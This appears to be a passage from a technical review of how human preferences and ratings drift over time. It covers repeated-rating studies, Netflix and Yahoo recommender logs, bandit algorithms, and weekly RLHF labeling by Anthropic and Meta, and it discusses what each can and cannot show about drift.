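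Developers can't check for these problems in most RLHF datasets, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding a small set of repeated items. If people contradict themselves about 32% of the time, about 2,100 repeated judgments would be enough to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. That would add about 2% to a dataset of 100,000 labels for each time gap the developer wanted to test.

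### Ratings after people have used an answer

People may also change their rating because they learn more about the answer. In a May 2026 proposal, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, recommend collecting one rating right after a conversation and another once the person has had a chance to act on it. They built a browser extension called BITE for this purpose, which works as follows:

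1. When a conversation with a chatbot falls under one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, BITE asks the person to rate it.
2. It then checks emails that the person opens in Gmail for the same topic and similar wording.
3. When it finds a match, it displays the original exchange and asks for a new rating.
4. It also asks permission to share the browsing history from the time between the conversation and the email.

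In a two-week trial, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and 32 of the 40 changes in trust were downward. Trust was the only one of the five qualities compared that showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and that change would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five qualities. The trial also had no comparison group who rated conversations again without a matching email. The follow-up asks whether people would now rate the conversation differently, which may itself encourage them to change their ratings.

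The interviews show more about why ratings change. One participant confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy, learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied, and then lowered the rating. This was a correction rather than noise or drift, since the participant presumably wanted an accurate answer all along. A developer should replace the original rating of that answer, but has no reason to give less weight to other old labels.

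### From days to months

These studies can't supply a variation budget, V, for chatbot raters. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, even the participants who completed all five sessions did so in only about eight days on average. They were paid laypeople making hypothetical moral choices, and nobody knows whether opinions about chatbot answers change at a similar rate.

The two kidney studies also focus on changes in individuals, but a model that serves everyone depends on the average preference. If half the raters moved toward response A and half moved equally far toward B, the average would stay the same, so V for the shared preference would be zero. A model personalized to each rater would still have to adapt.

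Even a reliable measurement over eight days would not show how fast preferences change over longer periods. Suppose a preference probability moved by five percentage points in that time. If it kept moving that much every eight days, in either direction, V over six months would be about 1.1. If people changed only while they got used to the task, V would stay at 0.05. By the earlier formula for separate options, the best window would be about eight times as long in the second case. To tell which case applies, a developer would have to give the same people the same pairs at several intervals over months, with some same-day repeats to measure noise.

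## Records from recommender systems and chatbots in use

Repeated surveys have followed a few hundred people for days or weeks. Companies that run recommender systems have dated records of what far more people clicked or rated, sometimes over years. But the system influenced what those people saw, so their clicks and ratings can change even if their preferences don't.

### Six years of movie ratings

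Netflix released more than 100 million dated ratings for a competition. About half a million customers gave these one-to-five-star ratings between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) used them to test whether a model predicts later ratings better if it allows for change over time.

Koren started from a factor model, which describes each customer and each movie by a list of numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. He then let the customers' numbers, the customers' average ratings and the movies' popularity vary over time. With 200 numbers per list, the root mean squared error fell 1.3%, from 0.8911 to 0.8799 stars, which was a large improvement by the standards of the competition. The time-aware model with 20 numbers per list was more accurate than the static one with 200.

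Much of the gain may not come from lasting changes in taste. Koren also compared simpler models, which ignore the match between customer and movie:

| What the model allows for | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| No change over time | 0.9799 |
| Changes in each movie's popularity | 0.9771 |
| Also a gradual change in each customer's average | 0.9731 |
| Also a separate effect for each customer on each day | 0.9605 |

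The daily effects account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Koren's possible explanations include a customer's mood, the influence of ratings given on the same day, and several people sharing one account. All three are closer to rater noise than to preference drift.

Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight, as discounting methods do. Predictions improved as he slowed the discounting and were best with none. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings also helped to show which movies are alike. If someone loved two movies in the same week of 2001, the movies probably have something in common, which is still useful to know in 2005. Old comparisons of chatbot answers could likewise help a reward model learn lasting features, even after the weights on those features have changed.

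In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered three explanations: new customers were less demanding, Netflix had become better at matching people with movies, or people had begun to use the scale differently. He rejected the first because customers who had been rating movies since before 2003 also gave higher ratings. To examine the other two, he split the model's predictions into a part that depends on the match between customer and movie and a part that doesn't. The part that depends on the match rose steadily from early 2004, while the other part jumped once, so both explanations probably hold. Koren suggested that Netflix might have changed the wording of the star labels, but he had no evidence of this.

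Neither explanation requires anyone's taste to change. Suppose half of all customers would give comedies four stars and the other half would give them two. If everyone watches comedies, the average rating is three. If the recommender learns to suggest them only to the first half, the average rises to four.

### Testing a new policy on old clicks

Ratings can't show how people would have reacted to movies they didn't watch. Yahoo addressed this problem for news by showing some visitors to its front page an article chosen at random from a small pool. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used about 36 million of these visits, from one week in May 2009, to compare ways of choosing articles.

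They tested the policies on the log, not on live visitors. This method is called replay:

1. Take the next visit in the log and ask the new policy which article it would show.
2. If Yahoo showed the same article, record whether the visitor clicked and let the policy learn from the result.
3. Otherwise, skip the visit without telling the policy anything.

With K articles in the pool, the policy's choice matches the random one with probability 1/K for any policy and any visitor, so the visits that remain are a fair sample. Li and colleagues proved that any sequence of results is as likely in replay as in a live test if visits are independent and come from the same distribution. With 20 articles in the pool, replay keeps only about 2 million of 40 million logged visits.

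The main new policy was LinUCB, a version of UCB that estimates each article's click rate from the visitor's features. On traffic where the system always showed the article that looked best, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy policy that treated all visitors alike. Most of this gain came from personalization, since ε-greedy with the same features got 10.8% more clicks than the version without them. Better exploration mattered more on the traffic used for learning, where UCB got 18% more clicks than ε-greedy when neither used features.

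LinUCB doesn't discount old data, and Li and colleagues left changing interests to future work. Old data was less of a problem for news because editors refreshed the pool of articles every hour, and the basic version of LinUCB started each new article without any data.

Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared replay with live traffic. Over ten days in November 2009, the click rates from replay closely matched the live ones, both for single articles and for the whole policy. To get this match, the researchers had to count consecutive views of the same article by one person as a single visit. Live visitors often saw the same winning article several times and probably became less likely to click on it, while visitors in the random traffic usually saw different articles.

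### What logged choices can't show

Replay makes preferences appear to drift faster. With 20 articles, the policy learns from only one visit in 20, while preferences change as much as they would for a live system that learns from every visit. By the earlier formula for separate options, the policy's lowest guaranteed loss per visit is about 2.7 times as high as the live system's, and its best window contains about one-seventh as many visits. A window tuned by replay would therefore be too short for a system that learns from all live traffic.

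Replay also misses changes that the policy itself would cause. In the earlier example of an app whose sensational headlines reduce trust, suppose the log comes from readers who saw a random headline each day. Whichever headline they see today, half of them saw a sensational one the day before. The average reward in the log is therefore 0.6 for plain headlines and 0.7 for sensational ones, so replay favors sensational headlines. In live use, always choosing plain headlines would produce a higher average reward than always choosing sensational ones. To find this out, the company would have to assign each reader to one policy long enough for their trust to change.

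Most systems don't choose options uniformly at random. Replay still works if every option had a known chance of appearing, but it discards more data. Suppose a system showed option A in 99% of a million visits and option B in 1%. To get a balanced sample, a developer would keep all 10,000 visits with B and a random 10,000 of those with A, which together make up 2% of the log. If the system had stopped showing B altogether, the log would not show whether people had since come to like it.

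### Preferences that return every week

*Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that follow a weekly routine. Its method, HyperBandit+, divides the week into 35 time slots. A neural network takes the current slot as input and produces the weights that a version of UCB uses to match people with items. Before the run, a language model writes user profiles and simulates clicks to give the learner initial data.

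They tested it on videos from KuaiRec, a dataset from a Chinese video app, and on ten months of Foursquare check-ins in New York and Tokyo. In each round, the learner chose one of 25 categories, such as "office" or "bar", and earned a reward if it picked the one the person had visited or watched at length. The table shows total reward as a multiple of what random choice earned.

| Method | KuaiRec | New York | Tokyo |
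|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.02 | 4.70 | 10.44 |
| HybridLinUCB | 2.53 | 4.04 | 10.31 |
| FactorUCB | 3.02 | 4.30 | 9.70 |
| DLinUCB | 2.22 | 4.07 | 7.96 |
| ADTS | 1.46 | 2.90 | 6.49 |
| HyperBandit | 4.55 | 7.99 | 13.93 |
| HyperBandit+ | 5.08 | 8.49 | 14.00 |

DLinUCB and ADTS, which discard old data when they detect a change, did worse than plain LinUCB on all three datasets. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the weekly pattern. When preferences recur, discarding old data removes information that would be useful again. On a Monday morning, for example, a learner that keeps only the last two days of data has data from the weekend but none from the previous Monday.

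The results provide little evidence about lasting drift. The KuaiRec data cover one real week, which the researchers resampled to make 16 weeks, so the pattern repeats by construction. The Foursquare data are in their real order, but they record where people went, not how they reacted to recommendations. Someone who goes to the office in the morning and a bar at night may not have changed their preferences. Giving LinUCB the time slot as a feature would be a simpler remedy, but the six baselines don't include this version.

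Shen and colleagues also claim a regret bound of order d^(2/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The proof covers a learner that restarts at fixed intervals, not the neural network. It also appears to repeat a mistake from the early proofs for linear bandits, because it bounds the error caused by stale data without the extra factor that the corrected proofs include.

### Weekly labels for language models

Developers of language models have also collected new labels at regular intervals, but mainly because the model changes. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the aim is to keep the reward model accurate as the language model's responses improve.

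*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, gives the most detailed early account. Anthropic first collected 96,000 comparisons of the helpfulness of earlier models' responses. Then, over about five weeks, it collected another 22,000 using RLHF models that it updated roughly weekly. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, Anthropic had raters talk to several versions at once, which is a simple form of exploration.

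To test whether data from later stages of the project helped, researchers trained one model on 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and another on the same number drawn evenly from all three. Raters clearly preferred the second model's responses. The two datasets differed both in the responses they contained and in when raters judged them, so the experiment can't show whether newer judgments helped in themselves. The improvement more likely came from better responses in the training data.

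Other figures from the project could also be mistaken for signs of drift. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of test comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better responses in the later stages, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

Raters' standards may have changed too. Bai and colleagues found smaller differences in score between their basic models than in an earlier experiment. They suggest this could be because they sampled responses differently, because the raters were different people, or because raters had come to expect more after talking mostly to better models. The last explanation would be preference drift caused by the system, but there isn't enough information in the record to separate it from the other two. The pool of raters changed during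 the project, and at one point roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data, so even a few departures could have affected the results.

Meta followed a similar weekly schedule for Llama 2 (2023), according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta started with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons and kept them in the training data throughout.

These accounts are several years old and don't show how developers collect labels today. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) notes that the data and training details are not fully accessible even for these two projects.

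### Why new labels are not a restart

These developers collected labels every week and added each new batch to the data they already had. The timing resembles that of bandit algorithms with scheduled restarts, but those algorithms discard their old data at each restart. Anthropic came closer to a restart by training a new model in each round instead of continuing with the old one, though it also kept the earlier data.

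Suppose raters' preference for one kind of response had fallen from 70% to 30% just as Anthropic's weekly phase began, and that every comparison tested this preference. After five weeks, about 63% of the pooled labels would still have favored that kind of response. At 4,400 new labels a week, it would have taken about 22 weeks for the new labels to outnumber the old.

A restarted bandit algorithm also tests every option again, while weekly labeling covers only what the current models produce. To get the benefits of a restart, a developer would have to discount or replace old labels and bring back rejected styles.

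### Dated votes on chatbots

Public voting sites could provide a longer record. On LMArena, for example, visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Because each vote is dated, researchers can plot how often a model, or a style such as long answers, wins each month. But a change in win rate isn't enough to show that voters' preferences have changed, because the models, the prompts and the people voting also change.

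A change in the mix of prompts can shift a model's overall win rate even when preferences stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes on coding prompts and 45% of votes on everything else. If coding prompts grow from 20% to 60% of the total, A's overall win rate rises from 48% to 54%. Comparing votes within each topic would remove this effect, as long as the prompts within a topic stay similar.

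New models cause a similar problem for claims about style. If long answers win more often in June than in January, voters may have come to prefer them, or the newer models may write better long answers. An analyst could avoid this problem by tracking votes between two models that stay unchanged for months. With 5,000 votes on the pair in each month, a shift of about two percentage points in the win rate would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

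That would still leave changes in who votes. Restricting the comparison to people who voted in both months would remove turnover, but those people are probably the site's most enthusiastic users. The prompts they write may also change as they learn what chatbots can do. Repeating stored pairs of responses, as in the surveys, would rule out changing prompts as a cause.
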